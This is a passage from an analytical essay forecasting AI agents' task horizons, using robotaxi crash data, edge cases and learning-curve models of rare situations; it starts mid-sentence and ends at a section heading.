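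*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's safety page uses the same method and had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If the human rates are treated as exact, the 95% intervals for these reductions are roughly 79–85% for injury crashes and 85–99% for serious ones.

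These results depend heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also weights the rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often the dense parts with the most crashes. The weighting is sensible, but much of the 90% reduction Waymo claims for San Francisco depends on the weighting.

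Neither baseline represents a careful driver, because both include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. No one knows how many miles such people drive, so their miles can't be excluded. Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter test. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92% below that of all drivers and 90% below that of drivers in recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

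About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty, which also lowers the injury figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which they deployed fell by as much as injury crashes.

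For forecasting task horizons, the change in Waymo's crash rate over time matters more than how the rate compares with that of human drivers. In the institute's data, the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. At that pace it would halve about every 21 months, which is close to METR's figure for Tesla. But the rates are based on only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the true change could be anything from a 62% fall to a 19% rise.

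Over a longer period, Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers has hardly changed. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found a rate 80% below the human one over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, to October 2023. In June 2026 the figure was 82%. Comparing Waymo's page with the previous quarter's version gives about 25 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 up to then. The implied human rate for those miles was also lower, so most of the apparent gain may come from driving on easier streets.

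The ratio may have stayed flat because other people's driving limits how far it can fall, even if Waymo's software kept improving. Nearly half of the injury crashes on Waymo's page are rear-end collisions. In the institute's sample of two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's car struck the other vehicle twice and was struck 13 times. Jang finds the same pattern across operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the numbers for human drivers were equal. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes that other drivers cause. Waymo also entered new cities and neighborhoods during these years, so keeping the crash rate steady required some improvement.

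There is much less data on Tesla. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles in Austin by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The Next Web puts the fleet's crash rate at about four times the human average. If only 22% of Tesla's reported crashes would have gone to the police, as with the older reports from all companies, counting only those would bring its rate close to the human one. The true share is probably higher, because the government raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025. Most of the Austin miles were driven with a safety monitor aboard. Tesla also redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't sort the crashes as the institute did.

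### Edge cases from 2025 and 2026

Waymo drove about as many driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 through 2024 combined. A situation that arises once in ten million miles now happens to its fleet about five times a quarter. Some of the failures in the news in 2025 and 2026 involved situations this rare, but others involved situations that every driver knows.

Some of the remaining edge cases were familiar situations, such as stopped school buses. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus that was letting children off, and federal regulators opened an investigation. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since August, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo then issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, on which it had already installed another update. The district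 reported more violations after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry.

School buses are on American roads every school day, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain self-driving cars' mistakes around them. A bus may be partly hidden, or may extend its stop sign after the car has begun to pass. The cars had to combine familiar cues correctly every time, and fixing the mistakes in some of these situations left mistakes in others.

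The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025 was closer to a true edge case. A fire at a substation cut electricity to about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. The cars could handle a dark traffic light. Waymo said that they treat one as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo then changed its system so that cars received information about regional outages and proceeded with less checking, though only another large outage will properly test that change.

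Each car had a small problem with a known solution, but that solution relied on a shared resource with only enough capacity for normal days. The event would barely change the yearly average of miles per failure. Using that average to judge risk means assuming that failures happen independently, but a power cut or a flood affects the whole fleet at once.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta in 2026 because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Suspending service protects passengers while the water is high, but it doesn't improve the cars' ability to judge water depth.

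Construction zones led to both the Cruise car's stop in wet concrete and California's freeway ban on Waymo. Road work is common, but its layout changes from day to day, and most of its particular forms are rare. Cones and temporary signs can contradict both the lane markings and a stored map. A developer who treats construction as one solved problem will keep finding new failures at construction zones.

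### How companies handle what their cars can't

Companies have relied heavily on restricting where and when the cars drive. Analysts object that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's published comparisons leave out freeways, and the five cities they cover get no appreciable snow. Such restrictions keep the cars out of some rare situations, so the software doesn't have to handle them. They also limit where the failure rate applies, since a rate measured on dry city streets doesn't predict performance on an icy mountain road.

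Remote assistance handles some of the rare situations that remain within the permitted area. A Waymo car can ask a person for information about the scene while the software keeps control. Based on California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, stopped cars received help once every 206 miles, thousands of times as often as injury crashes occurred.

| Event | Miles per event, Waymo | Miles per event, human drivers |
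|---|---|---|
| Remote help for a stopped car (California, third quarter of 2026) | 206 | – |
| Crash serious enough to report to police (2021–2024) | 780,000 | 250,000 |
| Crash with any injury (to June 2026) | 1.5 million | 270,000 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys (to June 2026) | 3.4 million | 620,000 |
| Crash with serious injury or death (to June 2026) | about 90 million | 4.7 million |

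At the 30 miles per hour that METR assumes for city driving, Waymo's 50% horizon would be under five hours if each request for help counted as a failure, and about 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, if only injury crashes counted. Whether Waymo looks far behind or far ahead of today's best agents therefore depends on which events count as failures.

Critics say that restricted areas and remote staff hide the remaining failures. Karpathy, for example, remarked that companies moved the driver out of passengers' sight. These hidden failures are hard to measure from federal records. Jang notes that Waymo listed no operator for its driverless cars while Cruise listed a remote one, and the reporting form doesn't distinguish a person who answers questions from one who steers. A car can also fail by stopping, which rarely counts as a crash. In Jang's data, when vehicles going the same way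 sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles.

Waymo replies that remote assistance has been part of the design from the start, and that an outside audit found its cars to be autonomous by industry standards. It also says its figures include crashes into its stopped vehicles. Because its cars drive millions of miles a week, Waymo argues, they regularly face challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and its crash rates couldn't be so low if the cars handled them badly.

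The crash record shows that the cars are not dangerous where they operate, but not that they can finish every trip alone. A car that stops and asks for help in time avoids the crash but still depends on a person. That hardly matters to someone who wants to ride across town, but it matters a great deal for forecasting when AI could do a job without people. For that forecast, the right comparison to the cars would be an agent that pauses several times a week to ask a colleague something.

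Companies also try to learn from the rare situations their cars meet, but the number of miles driven has been a weak guide to success. Tesla's supervised fleet passed ten billion miles in 2026, the amount Musk had said in January was needed for safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). By late April the fleet was adding 29 million miles a day, enough to meet a once-in-ten-million-mile situation about three times a day. Yet Tesla's unsupervised fleet was still tiny that June. Most of the miles were presumably uneventful, and a company has to find the useful moments and train on them effectively.

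Simulation lets developers repeat those moments and vary them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In February 2026 the company announced a simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that generates scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Being able to generate such scenes does not mean that practice in them transfers to real streets.

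Larger learned models are an alternative to fixing one situation at a time. A model that has learned what people mean when they block a lane with traffic cones might also cope with a row of trash cans, which a rule about cones wouldn't cover. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a neural network in version 12, which reached customers widely in 2024, and Waymo has also moved more of its system to large trained models. The tracker doesn't show that the switch made Tesla improve steadily faster. But a driving model has to run on a computer in the car and react within a fraction of a second, limits that most software agents don't face.

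### Koopman's argument and the record

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why the usual way of improving the cars might fail. Developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive again. This works if a modest number of problems cause most failures, but if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, developers can keep fixing problems without making the cars safe enough.

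Suppose a car meets a surprise it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, so that five million miles of testing produce about 500 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in a million miles, developers would see about 99 of them during testing, and fixing those would eliminate nearly all the failures. But if there are a million kinds, each arising once in ten billion miles, nearly all of the 500 surprises would be of different kinds, and fixing every one would remove only 0.05% of the failures.

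Koopman concluded that a car must handle new situations and also recognize when it doesn't understand one. Waymo's practice fits the second part, since a car that stops and asks for help doesn't need to have learned the situation. The power cut exposed the drawback of relying on this at scale. Koopman's argument thus allows for cars that are safe despite a long tail of unsolved situations, as long as they recognize when they are in one and someone can help.

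The argument depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix covers. In the example, each fix covers exactly one. If each also covered a thousand related kinds, the 500 fixes would remove up to half the failures. The school bus violations show that a fix can cover less than a company expects, even within one familiar category. Waymo's expansion into new cities suggests that fixes can also carry over to new situations, because its cars kept their advantage over human drivers on streets they hadn't learned before.

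Public data on self-driving failures fit a slower trend better than a stall. Tesla's distance between disengagements grew exponentially up to mid-2025, at roughly a third of the pace of the original task-horizon trend for AI agents, and later readings are too noisy to establish a break. In the California data, the clearest reversal came when Waymo took on harder driving. Further gains don't show up in Waymo's crash record because it has a floor. None of these data rule out a stall on the rarest situations, because companies have kept the cars out of many of them or handed them to people.

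These figures don't prove that the long tail caused the slower pace. Driving software also had to meet strict limits on computing power and reaction time, and Tesla was probably not the leading company. A 20-month doubling time is a reasonable pessimistic case for agents, as long as readers don't treat it as a measured effect of rare situations.

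## How fast a learner can cover rare situations

The driving record can't separate the effect of rare situations from the effects of permits, hardware and harder streets. A small mathematical model that leaves out those other factors can show what would happen to the horizon trend if the fourth premise of the long-tail objection were true and agents learned the remaining rare situations ever more slowly. The model is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are clearly wrong for today's agents.

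### A model of rare situations

Treat work as a stream of situations, and rank the kinds of situation from the commonest to the rarest. The k-th commonest kind makes up a share of the stream equal to

p_k = C / k^(1+a)

where C is the constant that makes the shares add up to one and a describes the tail. A smaller a means a heavier tail. When a is 1, the 100 commonest kinds cover 99.4% of all situations. When a is 0.25, they cover just under three quarters, and an endless list of rarer kinds makes up the rest.

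The learner in this model only memorizes. It fails on any kind of situation it has never met, and handles a kind perfectly after one example. After n examples it has probably met the kinds that turn up more often than once in n, and has missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary is the rank K at which p_K equals 1/n. Ignoring constants, K^(1+a) = n, so K = n^(1/(1+a)). The kinds beyond rank K together make up a share of about K^(−a), again ignoring constants. Substituting for K gives the unhandled share u, which is the chance that the next situation is of a kind the learner has never met:

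u(n) ≈ c × n^(−a/(1+a))

The chance that the next situation is of kind k and that none of the first n were is p_k(1 − p_k)^n. A fuller calculation adds this up over all the kinds. It gives the same power of n, with c about 0.69 when a is 1 and about 1.08 when a is 0.25.

Hutter (2021) derived this formula in *Learning Curve Theory* to explain why the errors of neural networks fall as a power of the amount of training data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same exponent in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by assuming that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that each skill takes some threshold number of examples. If the threshold is 50 examples instead of one, the learner needs 50 times as much experience for the same coverage, but the exponent doesn't change.

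The objection is right that this learner slows down. When a is 1, the learner still cannot handle 0.069% of situations after the first million examples, and a second million lowers that share by only 0.02 percentage points.

### From examples to horizons

Suppose an agent meets one situation per minute of human task time and fails the task whenever it meets a kind it can't handle. If u is the share of situations it can't handle, its failure rate is u per minute and its 50% horizon is (ln 2)/u minutes, so the horizon is inversely proportional to u.

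| Examples seen | Unhandled share, a = 1 | Horizon, a = 1 | Unhandled share, a = 0.25 | Horizon, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 1.7 hours | 17% | 4 minutes |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 17 hours | 6.8% | 10 minutes |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 167 hours | 2.7% | 25 minutes |

Extending the horizon takes much more experience when the tail is heavier. Doubling the horizon multiplies the experience needed by 2^((1+a)/a), which is 4 when a is 1 and 32 when a is 0.25. If experience doubles every six months, the horizon doubles every 12 months in the first case and every 30 months in the second.

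But in both cases the horizon grows exponentially. Each doubling of experience multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so the plot is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A heavy tail alone therefore makes the trend slower from the start but doesn't make it stall.

The line will bend only if something changes along the way. For example, the tail might get heavier farther out. If a were 1 among the kinds of situation agents have met so far and 0.25 among the rest, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to 30 as agents reached the heavier part. Someone who expects a slowdown for this reason needs evidence about the situations agents haven't met yet.

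### How well the model fits real networks

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but he thinks it captures a true reason for the power laws. Several groups have since looked in real networks for the features the model assumes.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 separate subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly once they had enough data, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average error fell smoothly. In language models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the rate at which prediction error fell with model size implied an a of about 0.08. A more direct method, which grouped 10,000 words and word fragments by the skill that the smallest model seemed to use to predict them, gave about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest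 assumption to be that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. Most words they examined got easier to predict at several model sizes, as if each drew on many skills.

The best evidence for the long tail comes from much larger experiments. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked tokens (words or fragments of words) through more than 110 training runs. A model's error on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The drop came at nearly the same point in runs repeated with a different random seed, so its timing depended more on the token than on chance. The times when tokens became learnable roughly followed a power law, and the researchers could reconstruct the smooth fall in average error from that distribution alone.

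However, a power law in the error doesn't prove that rare situations caused it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same formula for people and machines, and shows that differences between learners, or between the speeds at which parts of a network adjust, can produce the same curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also supports power-law frequencies, but describes networks as learning many skills gradually and in parallel instead of one after another.

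Real networks may learn rare cases faster or slower than assumed in the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network took only about twice as long to learn a skill that was ten times rarer. Once the network had learned the common skill, the rare one supplied almost all of the remaining training signal. But the data contained plenty of examples of both skills, so the result is little evidence about the rarest situations, which may not appear in the training data at all.

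Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that learning can be much slower. In many traffic situations a driver could reasonably do several things, but a recording contains only the one the driver did. Common situations therefore keep nudging the network in random directions even after it has learned them. Over n examples, the signal about a situation with frequency p grows in proportion to pn, while the random nudges add up in proportion to √n. The signal exceeds their sum only when n is around 1/p², whereas in Hutter's model 1/p examples are enough.

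This halves the exponent. If experience doubles every six months, the horizon would double every 24 months when a is 1 and every 60 months when a is 0.25. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data. This is the most pessimistic of these results, but it would only slow the trend, because the error keeps falling as a power of the data. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which 90% of the examples have an unpredictable label. Software is probably less affected where tests accept any working program, because the agent then gets the same feedback for different correct solutions.

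### What would produce a stall

The horizon would stall if experience stopped growing exponentially. Suppose developers have built up a stock of experience and then add an amount equal to that original stock every year. When a is 1, the horizon doubles each time the stock quadruples. The first doubling takes three years, the next takes 12, and the one after that takes 48. The horizon keeps growing, but to anyone waiting for it to reach one year, it would seem to level off.

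New text could run short. The 2026 paper *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* applies the quanta model to training that reuses the same text, and notes that repeated passes create no new rare skills. Computing power could run short too. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the computing power used to train leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond the end of the decade. A one-week horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a year in 2028, before that limit. On a slower trend, the limit might come first.

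Agents can also generate experience by practicing, but practice takes more computing power as tasks get longer. Patel notes that an agent has to do two hours' worth of work on a computer before anyone can see whether it did the job right. Suppose an agent learns one lesson from each attempt, however long the attempt is. Doubling the horizon then also doubles the computing power each attempt needs. If available computing power doubles every six months, this adds six months to the horizon's doubling time, making it 18 months when a is 1 and 36 when a is 0.25. The growing demands of practice are therefore another cause of a slower trend, as long as the computing power used for practice keeps growing exponentially.

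The horizon would also stall if agents could never learn some share f of situations. However much experience they gathered, their failure rate could not fall below f. With one situation a minute and f at one in 1,000, the horizon could not pass

(ln 2) × 1,000 ≈ 693 minutes, or about 11.6 hours.

A horizon of one work week is 2,400 minutes, so in this model f is at most one in 3,460 for the agents that reached it in November 2026. A one-year horizon would require an f below one in 173,000. These limits apply to METR's tasks, and f could be much larger in ordinary work.

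Such a ceiling is hard to see in the trend until the horizon gets close to it, because f hardly affects the horizon while f is small compared with the share of situations that agents have yet to learn. The horizon still grows at 90% of its original pace when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and at 50% when it reaches half. A trend that has been straight for seven years is therefore consistent with a ceiling a few doublings away, though it is not evidence for one.

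Forgetting could cap a learner's coverage. In Novikov's version of the model, a learner that meets a situation masters it with probability w if it hasn't already, and forgets it with probability v if it has. Its coverage levels off at w/(w + v), even with unlimited experience. If forgetting is a thousandth as likely as mastering, about one situation in 1,000 stays unhandled, and the horizon stops at the same 11.6 hours. Developers can test for forgetting and retrain, so forgetting is less worrying than situations that never appear in training.

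### Choosing what to learn from

The model also assumes that agents meet situations as often in training as they do at work, but developers can make rare situations more common in training. *Driving The Long Tail* describes a Mobileye system called Meteor that looks for patterns in the failures of a driving model. One possible pattern is that the driving model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, generates more if there are too few, and checks that the driving model fails on them before adding them to the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present this as their answer to the slow learning they derived. They don't say how much it reduces crashes, and their company has an interest in the method.

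The rare-situation model gives an upper limit on how much such selection can help. At natural frequencies, a learner needs about K^(1+a) examples to cover the K most common kinds, because it keeps meeting kinds it already knows. A developer who could pick one example of each kind would need only K. The unhandled share would then fall as n^(−a) instead of n^(−a/(1+a)). If the number of examples doubles every six months, the doubling time of the horizon would drop from 12 months to six when a is 1, but only from 30 months to 24 when a is 0.25. Selection helps less with a very heavy tail because most of the difficulty is the number of different kinds, which selection doesn't reduce.

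Perfect selection is also unrealistic, since a developer would have to know about a kind of situation before looking for examples of it. Wang and colleagues tried a milder form by giving more weight to text containing tokens that their model was about to learn. Error then fell 11% faster. That improvement is useful when training costs many millions of dollars, but it would barely change a doubling time.

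### Whether agents have to see a situation first

The weakest assumption is that a learner handles only what it has already seen. If that were true, agents' horizons could hardly have grown as fast as they have. By Patel's figure, computing power grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles about every six months. If experience grew at that pace, the horizon would take longer than six months to double, even with a very light tail, because the exponent a/(1+a) is always below 1. METR's latest doubling time is reportedly 3.6 months.

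The mismatch is much larger for the tails that Michaud and colleagues estimated from text. An a of 0.08 would give a doubling time of about six and a half years, so the horizon would not have doubled between GPT-2 and o3. It doubled nearly 12 times. Predicting text differs from completing tasks, and many prediction errors do no harm, so no one should expect the two exponents to match. Still, developers clearly got much more from each unit of computing power than a memorizing learner would. Some of that advantage may have come from better recovery after mistakes or from training data closer to the tasks, and some presumably came from generalization.

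How much generalization helps depends on whether it improves over time. Suppose each example teaches the learner g kinds of situation instead of one. If g stays fixed, the horizon is longer at every date but doesn't double any faster. With g at 1,000 and a at 1, it is about 32 times as long, but its doubling time is still 12 months. To shorten the doubling time to 3.6 months, g would have to double about every 2.6 months. So for the horizon to grow steadily at a faster rate than experience, agents would have to keep getting better at generalizing, or keep improving in some other way that this model leaves out.

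Many rare situations are new combinations of familiar parts, which may be why generalization helps so much. A thousand parts can form about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three. A learner that memorizes has to see every combination, but one that can combine what it knows needs to learn only the thousand parts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyzes a case where the learner must know several rules to classify one item. If an item involves eight rules and the learner is missing 1% of the rules, weighted by how often they come up, it fails on 7.7% of items. The analysis implies that needing more rules raises the error without changing the exponent of the learning curve, as long as the learner can combine the rules it has.

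Networks don't always manage this. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn facts such as a > b and b > c and then have to infer that a > c. Their success depends partly on whether the facts they have seen leave only one possible rule. The theory suggests that the same learning process could produce gradual generalization, sudden insight and lasting failure. If so, success on one kind of unfamiliar problem would be weak evidence about another kind.

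An experiment in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates unfamiliarity from difficulty using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers sorted the solutions by length and structure. Models had the most trouble when they had to plan ahead before carrying out a complicated intermediate calculation, even compared with solutions that had the same number of levels. Length alone didn't explain their failures. The trouble with planning ahead comes from difficulty, and seeing more unusual numbers wouldn't be enough to fix it.

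The model also leaves out how skills depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quanta theory for treating skills as independent, and notes that language models learn to predict from short word sequences before longer ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a 2026 overview, cites a study of partly trained language models that learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The overview adds that broad training can also supply what a network needs for a narrow skill. A network might therefore learn a rare skill early because its parts are common, or late because one part is missing.

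The clearest successes on unseen problems are in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, some with proofs that a computer checked step by step. Nobody had found these solutions before, so they can't have been in the training data. These results refute the assumption that an agent can handle only whole problems it has seen before, though many of the individual steps may have been familiar.

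The published solutions are weaker evidence about how often an agent would handle a new situation in ordinary work. When a computer can check the answer, an agent can fail many times and still succeed. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. With the same odds, an agent that gets only one attempt at migrating a customer's database will succeed 1% of the time. We also can't tell from the published solutions how many other problems the same systems failed to solve. Wherever people can build a reliable check, unfamiliar situations should hold agents back much less than they held back self-driving cars, which had to get each situation right the first time.

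### Learning on the job

An agent could also learn about a rare situation while working, as people do. Patel argued in 2025 that language models can't do this, and that this mattered more than their lack of raw intelligence. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get them to do small jobs for his podcast, such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. A human editor would have started at a similar level and improved. The models picked up Patel's preferences within a session but lost them when it ended.

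Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. Notes can carry some of what an agent learns, and some coding tools already summarized long sessions so that the agent could continue. Patel found these summaries fragile, because the tool would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work when the summary left out why the change had been made.

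In the model, Patel's complaint is about a share of situations that training before deployment can't cover. Every workplace has its own old systems and unwritten preferences, which are extremely rare in the world as a whole but come up every week for the people who work there. If one situation in 500 were of this kind and an agent failed each time, its horizon in that workplace could not pass 5.8 hours, however much its developers trained it. An agent that learned from its first mistake would not have this limit. Situations like these are probably the most plausible reason that horizons would stall in real work, and METR's self-contained tasks might not reveal the stall.

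The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that human learning differs only in degree from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts after good or bad results. People also notice when something goes well or badly and adjust. He said current AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples for each improvement, but was getting better at both. He also thought that something other than learning limited agents at most useful tasks. In software, they couldn't yet match people who had three hours, usually because they were confused or acted poorly, which more time on the job wouldn't fix.

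Progress since then supports Greenblatt's point about software. METR's longest measured horizon grew from under two hours for o3 to about a week in roughly 19 months, so the lack of human-like learning on the job evidently didn't limit agents to a few hours on self-contained tasks. This progress is much weaker evidence about Patel's example of an editor who understands a channel's audience after six months, because no task in METR's suite requires that kind of understanding.

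Patel didn't predict a long stall either. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and that by 2028 it could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. One of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario roughly agreed about the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would by then be speeding up AI research. That forecast assumes that agents can become good enough at research to speed it up without first learning on the job, which is part of the disagreement between the two.

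If agents learn on the job, running many copies becomes an advantage. Ten thousand copies of an agent, each doing 40 hours' worth of work a week, would together meet a once-in-50-years situation about four times a week. Patel expects copies to pool what they learn, which would make experience grow with the use of AI as well as with spending on training. Pooling helps with situations that many workplaces share, but it does little for practices specific to one company, which an agent would still have to learn on site.

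### Whether agents will run out of skills to learn

Some forecasters expect the trend to speed up, on reasoning that almost reverses the long-tail objection. They argue that agents fail at long tasks because they lack certain skills, such as keeping track of which parts of a job are finished. People have a finite number of skills that agents lack, and each doubling of task length requires fewer new ones. A person needs several new skills to go from working alone for one day to ten days, but perhaps hardly any to go from one year to ten. If agents acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last.

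Hutter's mathematics contains a version of this. If the number of kinds of situation is finite, the learner eventually meets nearly all of them, and the share it can't handle then falls exponentially with experience rather than as a power law. With 10,000 equally common kinds and one situation a minute, the horizon is about five minutes after 20,000 examples. It rises to 38 minutes after 40,000 examples, 34 hours after 80,000, and 51 working years after 160,000.

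But such a list can look endless for a long time. Hutter tested the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appeared only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first, then fell faster once the learner had seen most of the vocabulary. An agent's horizon could likewise follow a straight line for years before the list of missing skills began to run out.

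The argument is stronger for general abilities, such as planning and correcting mistakes, than for particular situations, because general abilities are probably limited in number. An agent can have those abilities without knowing how a particular company's billing system behaves, and there is no reason to think such facts are few.

Two assumptions about the abilities are also doubtful. The first is that an agent either has an ability or lacks it. Planning, for example, can keep improving well past the level that a day-long task demands. The second is that agents acquire abilities at a steady rate. Complete records of year-long projects are much scarcer than records of hour-long ones, and each takes longer to process, so the last few abilities could take as long to learn as the many before them.

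An agent could overtake people at some finite horizon while its own horizon kept doubling at the usual pace. Some people argue that the trend must eventually speed up, because an agent as good as a person at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. But METR's measure is based on how often an agent succeeds, not on how it compares with people, who would often fail at a project that took someone else ten years.

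The available test goes slightly against the finite-skills argument. If longer tasks required fewer and fewer new skills, each doubling of task length should add less difficulty than the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's data instead keeps rising steadily beyond 30 minutes. But the data include few tasks longer than a day, and the argument is mostly about tasks that take weeks or years.

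The disagreement has a fairly small effect on how long the step from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon would take. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, that step takes 20 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the step would take 16 months, and if each took 10% more, it would take 26. The assumptions diverge much more over longer spans, since the horizon would become infinite after 36 months if doublings kept getting 10% shorter.

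## What success curves reveal about where agents fail

An agent that fails half of its attempts at long tasks could be failing in two ways. It might make random slips, such as mistyping a file name, which could happen on any task and probably wouldn't recur on another try. Or some tasks might contain an obstacle it can't get past however often it tries. The long-tail objection is about obstacles, since it assumes there are situations an agent hasn't learned to handle.

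A success curve alone can't show whether an agent fails because it slips at random or because it meets rare situations it can't handle. Suppose agent A has a 1% chance of a slip that ruins the task in each minute of human task time. Agent B never slips, but 1% of minutes of work contain a situation it can't handle. Both succeed on about half of 69-minute tasks and a quarter of 138-minute tasks, so their curves are identical.

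The difference between the agents appears when they repeat a task. Agent A succeeds on about half of its attempts at every 69-minute task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. With eight attempts at each task and a reliable way to check the results, agent A would complete 99.6% of the tasks, while agent B would still complete only 50%.

### Constant and falling failure rates

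Toby Ord (2025) gives the simplest account of agents' success curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposes that each agent has a constant failure rate per minute of human task time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

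Ord's explanation was that a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would also mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes. His model has one adjustable number per agent, while METR's formula has two. Judged by eye, it fit the data about as well, although it somewhat overestimates 80% horizons.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the failure rate change with length:

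S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant when κ is 1, falls with length when κ is below 1, and rises with length when κ is above 1. When κ is 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the failure rate by 24%.

Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. Better models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ showed no clear trend. The table shows what the formula implies for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

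| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success, κ = 1 | Success, κ = 0.6 | Success, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% |

Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), persuaded by the consistency of Hamilton's estimates. If failure rates do fall during a task, that would count against the long-tail objection. An agent that got through the early part of a long project would become steadily less likely to fail, whereas according to the objection it should keep running into surprises.

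The data don't establish that the Weibull curve is right, though. Hamilton found that it fit better for seven models and METR's formula fit better for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same around the 50% horizon but differ greatly at very high reliability, where there is little data.

### Why mixing tasks makes the failure rate seem to fall

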